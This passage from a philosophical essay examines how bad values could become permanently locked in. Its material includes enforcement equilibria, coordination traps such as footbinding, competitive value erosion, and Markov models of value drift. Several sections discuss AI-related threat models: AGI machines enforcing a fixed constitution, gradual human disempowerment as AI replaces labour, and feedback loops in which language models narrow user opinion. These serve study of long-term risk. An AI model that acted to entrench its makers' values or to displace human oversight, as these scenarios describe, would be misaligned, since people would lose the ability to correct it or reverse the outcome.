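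The constitution could contain almost anything, including the values of the drift case. Suppose the people in that case were proud of the ceremony for sixty-year-olds and built such machines to protect it from future folly. Their values would have arisen without enforcement, but enforcement would preserve them from then on. If their great-grandchildren came to think the ceremony was murder, the machines would stop them from abolishing it. The chance of escape would fall sharply the day the machines took over, even though nobody's values had changed that day.

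### Enforcement without a ruler

Scott Alexander describes a society of daily electric shocks that has no dictator, constitutional AGI or similar enforcer. Its citizens must unite to kill anyone who refuses the shocks, speaks against the rules or fails to enforce them. Alexander assumes that the rules are so well established that everyone expects everyone else to follow them. He took the idea for this society from a passing remark by Bostrom about a dystopia that everyone hates, including its leaders.

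We can see why no one stops by assigning a value to each outcome for one citizen: 0 for a life without shocks, −10 for a life with daily shocks, and −100 for being killed by the neighbours.

| What the citizen does | If everyone else follows the rules | If everyone else has abandoned them |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the shocks | −10 | −10 |
| Refuses | −100 | 0 |

If the others follow the rules, refusing leaves the citizen 90 worse off than taking the shocks. Every citizen is in the same position, so no one gains by stopping alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which each person's choice is the best available given what the others are doing. But each citizen would gain 10 if they all stopped together.

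The citizen must also be willing to kill. Suppose a neighbour refuses the shocks, and joining the attack is so horrible that it makes the citizen worse off by 20. Standing aside is also a crime under the rules and would make the citizen worse off by 100, so the citizen joins in. The people who would punish the citizen for standing aside have the same reason to carry out the punishment. This answers the question about the guards differently from the constitutional AGI. No one at the top has to be loyal, because the rule against failing to enforce applies to everyone, including those who enforce that rule.

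Shared hatred of the system does little to end it. On these numbers, a citizen who thinks there is a chance *q* that the others will still enforce the rules expects −100*q* from refusing, which is better than the −10 from complying only if *q* is below 10%. So a citizen has reason to refuse only if more than 90% sure that the others have stopped enforcing them, and the ban on speaking out makes it hard to be that sure. Each citizen might suspect that most people hate the shocks and still not dare to refuse.

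Philosophers sometimes use cases like this to show that a terrible state could last without a dictator. The example does show that, but the state still depends on enforcement. The citizens kill anyone who refuses, and only that threat makes refusing a bad choice. Without it, refusing would be worth 0 and the shocks −10, whatever anyone else did, so people would stop at once. A week may pass without killings, but only because everyone expects anyone who refuses to be killed. The case therefore differs from conventions that people keep up without any punishment.

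Shared enforcement also lacks the weakness that Caplan found in totalitarian states, because there is no leader whose death could bring a reformer to power. When a citizen dies, the child who grows up in their place faces the same incentives as everyone else, and one compassionate newcomer changes nothing. The society could still end in other ways. An outside army could protect people who refused, or a large enough group could stop together if its members could plan in secret. The table shows only that no one gains by stopping alone, not that the society would last for a million years.

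### Punishment can sustain almost anything

Alexander's example is deliberately absurd, but its logic is general. The best-known statement of that logic is Boyd and Richerson's *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (1992). Theorists had used punishment to explain why people in large groups do useful things for one another, such as sharing food or fighting in the common defence, when each could leave the work to others. The words "or anything else" matter for judging bad states, because punishment that can sustain a useful practice can also sustain a useless or harmful one.

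Suppose that following a custom leaves a person worse off by *c*, helping to punish an offender leaves them worse off by *k*, and anyone who fails in either duty suffers a penalty *P*. People then follow the custom if *P* is greater than *c*, and they punish if *P* is greater than *k*. Neither condition depends on whether the custom does anybody any good, so a large enough penalty could sustain a custom of killing everyone at sixty as well as one of repairing the village dam.

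A penalty can hold a custom in place only if others can detect the offence, so attendance at a ceremony is easier to enforce than belief in it. The penalty also has to be worse than following the custom. People whom the custom would kill anyway have little to lose by refusing, unless the punishment also falls on their families.

It is harder to explain why anyone starts punishing. Punishers benefit everyone but bear the burden themselves, and Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that people who cooperate but leave the punishing to others can take advantage of them. Henrich and Boyd also report, from the 1992 paper, that if people punish because they privately gain more from it than they lose, punishment may spread at first but cannot become more than modestly common. Alexander avoids the problem by making failure to punish a crime. That works once everyone obeys the rule, but the first person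 to propose it would have no one to help enforce it.

Once almost everyone obeys, however, even a fearsome punishment may be only a small burden to maintain, because people rarely have to carry it out. If a punisher loses 20 by joining the attack and somebody refuses once in ten years, the average loss is 2 a year. If somebody refuses once a century, it is 0.2. The burden is greatest at the beginning, when offenders are common and punishers are few.

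People do seem willing to bear some of the burden of punishing others. In *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) cite laboratory and field evidence suggesting that people punish those who do not cooperate even in one-off encounters, where the punisher cannot hope for better treatment next time. They regard this as a puzzle because existing models predicted that such altruism among unrelated people would be stable only in small groups. Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles offered one solution in a 2010 model, described in Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation*. In the model, would-be punishers first signal their willingness and act only when enough others have signalled too. No one has to punish an offender alone, so the burden on each punisher is smaller.

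These models are about cooperation that benefits the group, so they do not show that harmful customs arise as often. Groups weakened by harmful customs may lose out to other groups. But a quorum of punishers could also form around a bad custom, particularly if its members sincerely approved of the custom at the time. Their descendants could stop believing in the custom and still punish people who break it, because each of them would have reason to fear punishment from the others.

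People also sometimes enforce norms they do not believe in, as Willer, Kuwabara and Macy studied in experiments in 2009. They may fear punishment for failing to enforce the norm, or they may want to seem sincere. Where people are suspicious of the half-hearted, someone who merely goes along with a custom may look like a secret opponent, and can dispel that suspicion by denouncing an offender. The neighbours then see one more apparent believer and become more careful themselves. A society in which almost everyone had private doubts could therefore look much like one in which everyone approved.

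This matters for recognizing a desired dystopia, because cheerful obedience is poor evidence of approval wherever people suffer for showing reluctance. The drift case avoids this problem by assumption, since its people truly approve and leave the rare objector alone. A real society with the same values might be less tolerant. If a man declined his ceremony at sixty, his friends might stop visiting and nobody might be willing to marry his daughter. If people treated him this way to make others attend, the ceremony would have shared enforcement, however mild, and some of the smiling guests at the next one might be there because they feared the same treatment.

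## Bad states that last through incentives alone

Suppose a man declines the ceremony at which he is due to die, and his neighbours won't let their sons marry his daughter. They may refuse only because they worry that her children would also have trouble finding spouses, and not to make anyone attend. In that case nobody is punishing the family, but the man still has the same reason to go to his death.

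A bad state can last without enforcement even if most people would rather live differently. This can happen because each person needs to match what others do, or because those who give up something valuable get ahead of those who keep it.

### Conventions that nobody can leave alone

In a coordination trap, everyone would be better off if they all changed together, but anyone who changes alone is worse off. Gerry Mackie's *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996) explains footbinding, the Chinese custom of bandaging girls' feet so tightly that they stayed about four inches long, as a trap of this kind.

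In this example, two families each have a son and a daughter, and each family hopes to marry its children to the other's. The numbers below are illustrative, and the first in each pair is the value to the first family.

| First family | Second family binds | Second family does not bind |
|---|---|---|
| Binds | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Does not bind | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both families bind, the children marry but the daughters are crippled. If neither binds, the children marry and the daughters can walk. If the families differ, each finds the other's daughter unsuitable and there are no weddings. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, although everybody is worse off when both families bind. If one family stops binding alone, its payoff falls from 1 to 0, but nobody imposes that loss as a penalty, whereas the neighbours in Alexander's shock society do impose penalties.

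A family that thinks there is a chance *q* that the other will stop binding expects a payoff of 2*q* from stopping and 1 − *q* from continuing, so it should stop if *q* is above one third. Two families can become that confident by talking. Mackie points out that their promises are self-enforcing, because each family wants to keep its promise if it expects the other to do so.

Millions of people cannot simply promise one another to switch together. In September 1967 Sweden changed from driving on the left to driving on the right, as the rest of continental Europe did. Even if every Swede had already thought the right was better, they could not have switched one driver at a time. A religious party in Pakistan, where people drive on the left, once told the pious to drive on the right. It withdrew the decree within two weeks because of serious accidents.

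People may also not know they are in a trap. Mackie describes "belief traps", in which people cannot revise a belief because testing it seems too dangerous. Some groups in Nigeria that practise female genital cutting believe that a baby will die if its head touches the clitoris during birth, and no mother wants to risk her baby to find out. If a custom affects every girl before puberty, women also have no one to compare themselves with, and after enough generations people forget that anyone ever lived otherwise.

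### How footbinding lasted and how it ended

Footbinding began when a girl was about six to eight. Her family bent her four smaller toes under each foot, forced the sole toward the heel and kept her feet bandaged day and night. The worst pain lasted six to ten years, and perhaps one girl in ten died.

Mackie traces the custom to the imperial court of the Song dynasty (960–1279), where the emperor kept thousands of women and wanted to be sure that their children were his. Women who could barely walk were easier to guard. Families just below the court bound their daughters' feet to marry them upward, and the families below them did the same, so the custom spread down the social scale. Power therefore helped to create footbinding, but the custom outlived the conditions that produced it. Once men believed that a woman with natural feet would be unfaithful, and women believed that no man would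 marry a woman with natural feet, ordinary parents had reason to bind their daughters' feet. By 1835 the custom affected 50% to 80% of Chinese women, depending on the place.

Footbinding long survived both legal bans and criticism. The Manchu rulers tried to abolish it in 1665 with intimidating penalties and issued another edict in 1847, but failed both times. Liberal scholars condemned it throughout the nineteenth century, with no apparent effect.

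In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons gave the daughters men to marry. Chinese reformers took up the method, and the Anti-Footbinding Society they founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. The reformers also explained the harm binding did and told people that the rest of the world managed without it.

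A numerical example shows why the pledge and the publicity worked together. Suppose a marriage market has about a hundred families, and binding is worth 0 when everyone binds. As more families stop binding, natural feet become more valuable because there are more families to marry into. Binding also becomes more valuable, because a bound daughter has fewer rivals with equally small feet.

| Other families with natural feet | Natural feet, before publicity | Binding, before publicity | Natural feet, after publicity | Binding, after publicity |
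|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 30 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 4 |

Before the publicity, a family with 30 partners in the pledge does as well as it did when everyone was binding, so an association of that size can form without making its members worse off. The tipping point is about 60 families with natural feet, and below it outsiders have no reason to join. The publicity makes binding look worse and natural feet look better, which lowers the tipping point to 20. The 30 families in the association are already past it, so everyone else now wants to stop binding too.

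In the example, a member with 30 partners could still gain 1.5 by secretly binding its daughter's feet before the publicity has worked, although Mackie writes that the temptation to break the pledge disappears once the association reaches the break-even size. Until the tipping point, members keep the pledge partly because breaking a public promise would damage the family's honour. Members may therefore need a little shared enforcement to escape a bad state that lasts without enforcement.

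Once foot-binding began to decline, it ended quickly. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area 125 miles south of Peking, the rate was 99% in 1889, 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. These must be figures for successive groups of girls, because grown women's feet did not recover. The convention theory predicts a sudden end, since a custom that people keep only because others keep it should collapse once enough of them stop.

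How much the pledges contributed is less certain. The anthropologist Hill Gates surveyed Chinese women and found that hardly any remembered direct propaganda against footbinding. She thinks girls with bound feet had contributed to their households by making textiles at home, and that binding declined when factories made the same goods more cheaply. Mackie replies that reformers could have influenced villagers indirectly, and that Gates's evidence complements his own. If Gates is right about the countryside, footbinding ended there because the incentives changed, with little deliberate coordination.

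Better evidence for coordination comes from Africa. In 1996 Mackie predicted that pledges could also end female genital cutting. Two years later, he learned that villagers in Senegal who had never heard of his article had invented the same method. It had succeeded in the village of Malicounda, and neighbouring villages were making their own pledges. A 1980 survey of Somali university students also shows the gap between wishes and plans that one would expect in a trap. About 60% of the women thought the practice should be abolished, but 66% planned to have it done to their daughters.

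Real customs rarely last through incentives alone. A twelfth-century account describes how footbinding spread until people were ashamed not to practise it, which suggests some shared enforcement. But footbinding did not depend on shaming, because parents who cared only about their own son's marriage would still have rejected a bride with unbound feet.

### How large a minority has to move

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured a tipping point directly. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. A pair earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Players saw only their own and their partner's choices, yet every group soon settled on one name.

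The researchers then added people who had instructions to always use the same new name. Where these people made up less than 25% of the group, on average only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. Where they made up 25% or more, most of the others switched. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one comparison, a single extra person made the difference between failure and success.

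Centola and colleagues do not claim that 25% is universal. Earlier estimates ranged from 10% to 40%, and in their model the threshold depends on how many past encounters people consider when choosing. The players also had no attachment to the name they gave up. When the researchers simulated people biased toward the old convention, the minority had to be only slightly larger, but no experiment tested this.

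A tipping point makes escape fast once it starts, but it can also make escape very unlikely to start by accident. Suppose each person has an independent 5% chance of becoming a committed dissenter, and a quarter of the group must dissent at once for the group to escape. The chance of this is about one in a thousand in a group of 24, and far below one in a billion in a group of 240. These odds don't apply when organizers persuade people to dissent together, so a large society's chance of escaping a coordination trap depends mostly on whether people can organize.

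The new name in the experiment was no better than the old one, so a committed quarter of a society could presumably also move it to a worse convention. Centola and colleagues mention the Chinese government's use of anonymous commenters to steer online discussion as a possible application.

### The QWERTY dispute

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous alleged coordination trap. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew how to use them. An early accident of design thus survived even though a better layout, which August Dvorak patented in 1936, was available. David cited US Navy tests in which retraining typists on Dvorak's layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

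Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the facts in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy tests badly designed and noted that Dvorak may have been involved in them. A 1956 study for the US government had found no advantage in retraining. They also pointed out that if retraining paid for itself in ten days, a large employer could have retrained its own typists and kept the profit without waiting for everyone else. The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran laboratory markets to see whether people would stay with an inferior product, and reported in 2009 that they never did.

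QWERTY is therefore weak evidence that people stay stuck with seriously inferior conventions. It is better evidence of path dependence, since a different early layout might well have won. Railways also illustrate path dependence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, notes that the United States had more than twenty incompatible track gauges before the Civil War, and that the Union's victory helped one of them become the standard. This shows that an accident can settle which convention prevails, but it doesn't show that the wrong gauge won.

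The critics' argument has less force against footbinding. A firm may profit by organizing a change, but no single family could change what all the others looked for in a bride, and anyone who tried would have had no way to charge the families who benefited. Players in laboratory experiments also don't risk their daughters' marriage prospects, as these families did.

### Competition that removes what matters

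Incentives can also make a society worse through competition. In *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020), the political scientist Allan Dafoe describes value erosion, in which countries, companies or autonomous AI systems with bad values spread because they outcompete others. If caution slows a company down, competition pushes it to be less cautious. Dafoe argues that the same pressure applies to anything people value that makes them less competitive.

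The incentives differ from those in the marriage example. Suppose two rivals can each keep something they both care about, such as time for their families, or give it up to gain an advantage. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to one of them.

| What this rival does | If the other keeps it | If the other gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | 3 | 0 |
| Gives it up | 4 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma: each rival does better by giving it up whatever the other does, so both end with 1 when both could have had 3. Exchanging promises does not solve the problem, because a rival who believes the other's promise still gains by breaking their own.

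In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom explores where such competition might lead. Play, humour, art and friendship may have helped our ancestors to survive, but nothing guarantees that they will stay useful. In one of his scenarios, people who only work displace those who still make time for these things. In another, minds running on computers replace parts of themselves with standard modules that do each task better, until no conscious minds are left, even though the economy is more advanced than ever. This could happen without anyone wanting it. It would be an extreme case of what his earlier classification calls a "whimper".

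A small disadvantage in growth can shrink a group's share to almost nothing if it lasts long enough. Suppose one group spends some of its income on art and care for the elderly and grows by 2% a year, while an equally large group spends nothing on them and grows by 2.2%. After a thousand years the first group has about 12% of the total, and after five thousand it has about one part in 18,000. It still grows throughout, so it loses nothing it had unless the other group takes resources from it or resources run out. They would run out on one planet, where nothing can grow at 2% a year for thousands of years.

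Several conditions must therefore hold before value erosion is irreversible:

- Giving up what matters has to remain an advantage. If people who never rest make worse decisions, competition will favour rest.
- No authority or agreement can restrain the competitors, including new ones that appear later.
- Those who keep the old values must die out or become too weak to defend themselves. A small group that survives securely could preserve those values and spread them again if conditions changed.
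- The winners must not take up the old values again once they are safe. A victor without rivals could afford art and friendship, unless competition had produced a victor who did not want them.

Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control this kind of evolution in the long run. It could tax the ruthless, subsidize whatever is worth preserving, or forbid some kinds of competitor.

### Gradual disempowerment

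Competition between human societies has so far been limited because the winners still needed people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove this limit without any machine rebelling or seizing power.

The argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work and thought. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. States have needed educated workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers, which gave even some autocrats a reason to build schools and extend rights. Harmful ideologies have needed living followers, so communities that adopted the most destructive ones tended to fail, and the ideologies failed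 with them.

Suppose that AI systems become better and cheaper than people at almost every task. Firms that insist on close human supervision lose business to firms that don't. Wages fall, so people have less influence as consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, while AI gives it better ways to influence them. Ideas could spread among machines even if they harmed the people who held them.

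Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another. A government might try to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers could spend those profits on changing policy and public opinion, which would earn them more. Anyone who resisted the pressure would fall behind those who gave in. Making each AI system do what its owner wants would not prevent this, since the owners are under the same pressure.

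The milder possible outcome is relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than today but no longer have much say over what the economy produces or where society is going. The harsher one is absolute disempowerment, in which people cannot reliably get food, land or energy because machines can use those resources more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues count even the milder form as an enormous loss of human potential.

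They call the loss "effectively irreversible" because people would no longer have the means to reverse it. A strike, for example, has no effect if the employer does not need workers. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) makes a similar claim about government, also without assuming a dictator or a hostile machine. Institutions would come to treat human deliberation as a burdensome delay and remove it, and the loss would become permanent once people could no longer contest decisions.

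Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that people in this scenario are too passive. He says that the scenario's feedback always makes matters worse, whereas in real societies growing harm also provokes opposition. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–1812, and rural labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Screenwriters have already gone on strike for limits on AI. The next workers to lose their jobs may be skilled professionals, who are better able to organize. Fear of what AI might do could also set off a political upheaval before AI can do it.

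Jedlička also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stronger labour protection and stricter AI laws than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party has more control over China's economy. He therefore expects futures that branch, reverse or break into conflict, instead of one smooth decline.

This makes the scenario less likely to unfold smoothly, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that people could still lose control permanently. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but think growing economic and political pressure would defeat the attempt. The disagreement is therefore mostly about timing. Opposition is most likely to work while factories, tax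 offices and armies still need people, and all the historical examples come from such times.

A country that restricts AI preserves alternatives, as the third condition for recovery requires. But if the restrictions make it poorer or weaker than its rivals, it faces more pressure to lift them. Whether variety among countries protects people therefore depends on whether the cautious ones can defend themselves.

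### When an agreement is enough

People can replace a bad convention if they know of a better one, want it and can organize enough of their neighbours. They don't need a permanent enforcer, because once the new convention is established, nobody gains by leaving it. A bad convention can still last for centuries, as footbinding did, particularly if people have forgotten the alternative or a government stops them from meeting.

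An agreement to stop competing is harder to keep, since each party still gains by breaking it. The agreement has to include every serious rival, and the parties must be able to detect and punish cheating. A world authority strong enough to enforce the agreement forever could also preserve a bad constitution forever. Preventing value erosion may therefore mean accepting a greater risk of enforced lock-in.

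Timing matters more in competition than in conventions. Chinese parents were as able to stop binding their daughters' feet in 1900 as their ancestors had been in 1500. But if competition has eliminated everyone who cared about what was lost, or left them with no influence over those who replaced them, nobody is left who could make an effective agreement. People who have lost only relative power might still have enough wealth or votes to recover their position, but they have less with each year they wait.

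A pledge association would not help in the drift case, because people look forward to the ceremony and no one would join. If most people privately dreaded it and went only for their children's sake, a determined minority might end it within a generation, as happened in Tinghsien.

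## Whether bad values can last when nothing holds them in place

The killing in the drift case continues only because people approve of it. They came to approve by drifting, so they could presumably drift back. Someone who thinks that lock-in requires enforcement can build an argument on this:

1. Values that drifted into a bad state can drift out of it.
2. If nothing prevents a return, there is some chance of one in every century.
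3. Anything that has some chance of happening in every century is certain to happen eventually.
4. So the bad state will end, and drift alone locks nothing in.

If the argument works, the drifted world is like the stifling religious age that Bostrom was willing to call endurable, provided it passed.

The third premise is correct if the chance stays the same. A bad state with a 1% chance of ending each century has only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand centuries, and the odds keep falling after that. But values can recover only while people exist. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel applies the same reasoning to human survival in his essay *Against Longtermism*. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022), he argues that if each century carries a 1% risk of destroying humanity, the risk "will eventually catch up with us", so we cannot last a million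 years. If the drifted world has a 1% chance per century of recovering decent values and a 1% chance of extinction, the two are equally likely to come first. In half of all cases, then, people are still holding the ceremony when the species dies out.

### A world that turns bad and back again

In a simple model that ignores extinction, a world has either good values or bad ones. In any century, good values have a 2% chance of turning bad, and bad values have a 1% chance of turning good. Bad periods then last 100 centuries on average and good periods 50, so in the long run the world has bad values two thirds of the time.

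| Centuries later | Chance of being bad, if it started good | Chance of being bad, if it started bad | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 99.0% | 97.0 points |
| 10 | 17.5% | 91.2% | 73.7 points |
| 50 | 52.1% | 73.9% | 21.8 points |
| 100 | 63.5% | 68.3% | 4.8 points |

After *n* centuries the difference is (1 − 0.02 − 0.01)<sup>*n*</sup>, or 0.97<sup>*n*</sup>. It is about 5% after 100 centuries and less than one part in ten trillion after 1,000.

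Every bad period in this world eventually ends, as the argument predicts, but the good periods also end, and they are shorter. The certainty that humanity would recover from the ceremonies is less comforting because it would also certainly relapse.

The shrinking difference also explains a common objection to trying to improve the distant future, that the effects of present actions "wash out". Reformers who made sure this world started out good would have helped people living a thousand years later a great deal, but people living a hundred thousand years later almost not at all.

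Hilary Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). In their version, the expected difference in value between two actions fades so quickly that the near-term effects usually matter most. They accept that this is true of some decisions, but think it fails when the world might soon enter one of several persistent states, which it can be expected to stay in for an extremely long time. If those states differ in value, raising the chance of a better one has effects that last as long as the states do. Their clearest example is extinction, since humanity would have hardly any chance of evolving a second time.

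Many people who raise the objection accept this exception and conclude that preventing extinction matters far more than improving the survivors' values. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill replies that extinction is less of an exception than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilization on Earth. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would someday settle our part of space. Preventing extinction would then mainly affect who lives here rather than whether anyone does. Judging how much that matters requires comparing how well different civilizations are likely to turn out, which the objector said nobody can predict.

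In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel argues that nobody can be justified in believing that anything we could do now will have a non-negligible good influence a billion or more years from now. He makes no exception for extinction. But his argument concerns what people can foresee and influence, and a bad set of values could last a billion years even if nobody alive today could predict it or do anything about it.

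Even in the two-state world, reformers could have a lasting effect by lowering the chance of turning bad. Cutting that chance from 2% per century to 0.5% would reduce the share of time the world spends in a bad state from two thirds to one third, for as long as the lower chance lasted.

### When the chance of escape keeps falling

In the two-state world, a bad period is as likely to end in its hundredth century as in its first. Suppose instead that a bad world has a 50% chance of escaping in its first century, 25% in its second, and half the previous chance in each century after that. The chance that it is still bad is 50% after one century, 37.5% after two and about 30% after five. It then levels off at about 29%, which is the chance that the world never escapes. A world that hasn't escaped after five centuries has a 97% chance of staying bad forever, although escape remains possible in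 every later century.

| Escape chance in successive centuries | Chance of never escaping |
|---|---|
| 1%, 1%, 1%, … | 0 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, … | 0 |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25, … | 50% |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, … | 29% |

Escape is certain only if the total of the chances in each century grows without limit. If the chances are one half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, their total never exceeds 1, so escape is not certain. Chances of one half, a third, a quarter and so on also shrink toward zero, but slowly enough that their total grows without limit.

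So something can have some chance of happening in every century and still never happen. A defender of the argument can repair it by strengthening the second premise to say that, without enforcement, the chance of a return never falls below some fixed minimum, or at least does not fall too fast, but the premise is then no longer obvious.

Values have changed a great deal over history, including many that powerful people tried to preserve, which gives some support to the idea that bad values would not last. MacAskill doubts that this tells us much about the future. He compares it to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in a slot. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, thinks advanced technology could greatly weaken many past sources of change, including governments' limited control over what goes on, natural disturbances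 and the wish to improve things. He thinks competition between societies is more likely to remain a source of change.

A better reason to expect a minimum is that the case against killing people at sixty will be as good in ten thousand years as it is now, and any thoughtful person could rediscover it. Finnveden and colleagues think that everyone who pursued philosophy ambitiously enough might reach much the same values, whatever they valued at first, for instance if there are moral facts to discover. This would help only a society that wanted to do philosophy and act on the results. The people in the drift case did not acquire their values through arguments, so an argument might not change those values.

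Purely random drift need not come back either. A walker taking random steps on a flat grid is certain to return to the starting point eventually, but one who can also step up and down has only about a 34% chance of ever returning. Values can vary along far more than three dimensions. But people could escape by reaching any acceptable set of values, not just the one their ancestors had, so the low odds of return apply to values only if acceptable ones are a small part of what is possible.

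### Values that protect themselves

Some values make their own loss less likely. MacAskill's example is a person who wants to obey a favourite religious teacher and also wants to keep that preference. This person would see losing interest as a danger and avoid whatever might cause it, whereas someone who only wanted to obey might lose interest and not mind. In the drift case, people might come to regard doubt about the ceremony as a kind of illness and distract themselves with something pleasant whenever they felt it coming on. Few doubts would then last long enough to spread, even though nobody punished the doubters.

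People can now protect their values in this way only clumsily, by choosing their friends or what they read. MacAskill expects that they will eventually be able to alter their own beliefs and preferences precisely. This would be easiest for digital people, whose minds would run on computers as code that could be edited. A zealot could make himself so certain of his religion that no evidence would change his mind. A party loyalist could make her loyalty permanent to show how deep it was.

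This might not be limited to extremists. MacAskill imagines strong social pressure to adopt an unshakeable horror of whatever views one's community finds unacceptable. If neighbours apply that pressure to keep people in line, it is shared enforcement. But once everyone has given in, the pressure can stop and the values will last without it.

As long as people die, values last only if each generation passes them on to the next. Parents could do this reliably if they could choose their children's moral views. MacAskill expects most of the minds people create in future to be AI systems, whose preferences their makers will choose. Values could then pass unchanged to most of the next generation, even if human children still came to disagree with their parents.

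### Whether designing people to agree is enforcement

Parents who choose their children's values are harder to classify than a dictator who designs his citizens never to rebel. A couple in the drift case who give their daughter a cheerful attitude to dying at sixty may only want her to be happy and, as they understand it, good. They would make the same choice even if no other child shared the attitude. So they help to keep society as it is without trying to.

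They also don't overrule anyone. A border guard who stops a man acts against what the man wants, but the daughter has no moral views yet, and she will be glad of the choice when she grows up. Her inability ever to object may make the design worse than policing, and may be a good reason to condemn it, but it doesn't make the design a form of enforcement.

One could define enforcement more broadly, as anything people do that makes later dissent less likely. Ordinary upbringing would then count, since parents who teach their children not to steal make theft less common, and every set of values that has outlived one generation has depended on some such teaching. Lock-in would require enforcement in this sense. But that would no longer be a reason to worry less about the drift case, because a world without rulers, police or hostile neighbours could still contain all the enforcement that lock-in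 needs.

### Feedback that removes the alternatives

People are unlikely to return to values that nobody around them holds or remembers. Chinese parents who had forgotten that women once had unbound feet were in this position, though they could at least learn from foreigners. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a newer way alternatives might disappear. Language models learn opinions from people, repeat them to users, and then learn again from users they have already influenced.

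In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system try to estimate the same unknown quantity. In every round, each person takes a fresh, imperfect measurement and tells the AI system their overall belief. The AI system combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. People mistakenly treat this report as independent evidence, when it already includes what they said. Someone who guesses 60 and hears that the answer seems to be about 60 becomes more confident. In the next round they report that greater confidence, which the AI system then includes in what it reports back to them.

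The result depends on how much the AI system and the people trust each other. Let λ<sub>1</sub> be the weight the AI system gives to each person's belief and λ<sub>2</sub> the weight each person gives to the AI system's, where a weight of 1 means the other's belief counts as much as one's own. With *m* people, the group arrives at the truth if *m*λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub> is 1 or less. If it is more than 1, the group is certain to settle on something false. For a hundred people, this happens even if both weights are only slightly above 0.1.

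The false belief lasts in the model because people's confidence grows faster than the evidence, even though nobody enforces the belief and evidence against it keeps arriving. With a hundred people and weights of 0.11, confidence eventually grows by about 10% a round, while the number of new measurements per round stays the same. Each round's measurements therefore change people's minds less than the previous round's did, much as in the world where the chance of escape keeps halving.

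The model leaves out several things that would help people escape. The people in it never realize that they are counting the same evidence twice. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger, so a huge number of users does not guarantee the bad result. Fact-checking would pull the group back toward the truth, as would anything AI systems learn from sources other than people.

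Next, the researchers used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play a hundred people with opinions taken from a debating forum on Reddit. These simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority" and revised their opinions. The same model played the authority, which formed its views by reading theirs. On all four topics, including whether a declining population is good for the young, opinions became less varied and the group ended up near one extreme. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the simulated people got no new evidence from outside, and their instructions told them how far to trust the authority.

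The real-world data came from WildChat, which contains about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on moral, political and religious ones. They expected the trend to turn downward whenever a version trained on newer human data replaced an older one. On their main measure, it did so at all three replacements they could study. Over the whole year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, variety declined after new versions on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

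They call this early-stage evidence and do not yet know why the drops occurred. What people type to a chatbot may also differ from what they value, and we can infer very little about centuries from a year of slight narrowing.

### How a temporary state becomes permanent

A state of affairs that is secure for only a short time may last long enough for people to make it more secure. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He imagines a world government whose leaders will very probably stay in power for ten years. They use that time to make it very likely that they will keep power for another twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty more, and so on.

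Such a government can last forever only if its odds of survival also improve from one stage to the next. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each stage, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or about ten thousand years. A government with a 90% chance of surviving each decade has the same 35% chance of lasting just a century. But at a constant 90% per stage, the chance of surviving every stage is still zero. If the risk of failure instead halves with each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the government has an 81% chance of never falling.

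These leaders rely on enforcement, but something similar could happen in a population without leaders. A generation slightly surer of its values than its parents were might teach those values a little more thoroughly and leave its children surer still. MacAskill mentions a world that at first commits to only a few minimal moral norms, which then lead to a more thorough lock-in.
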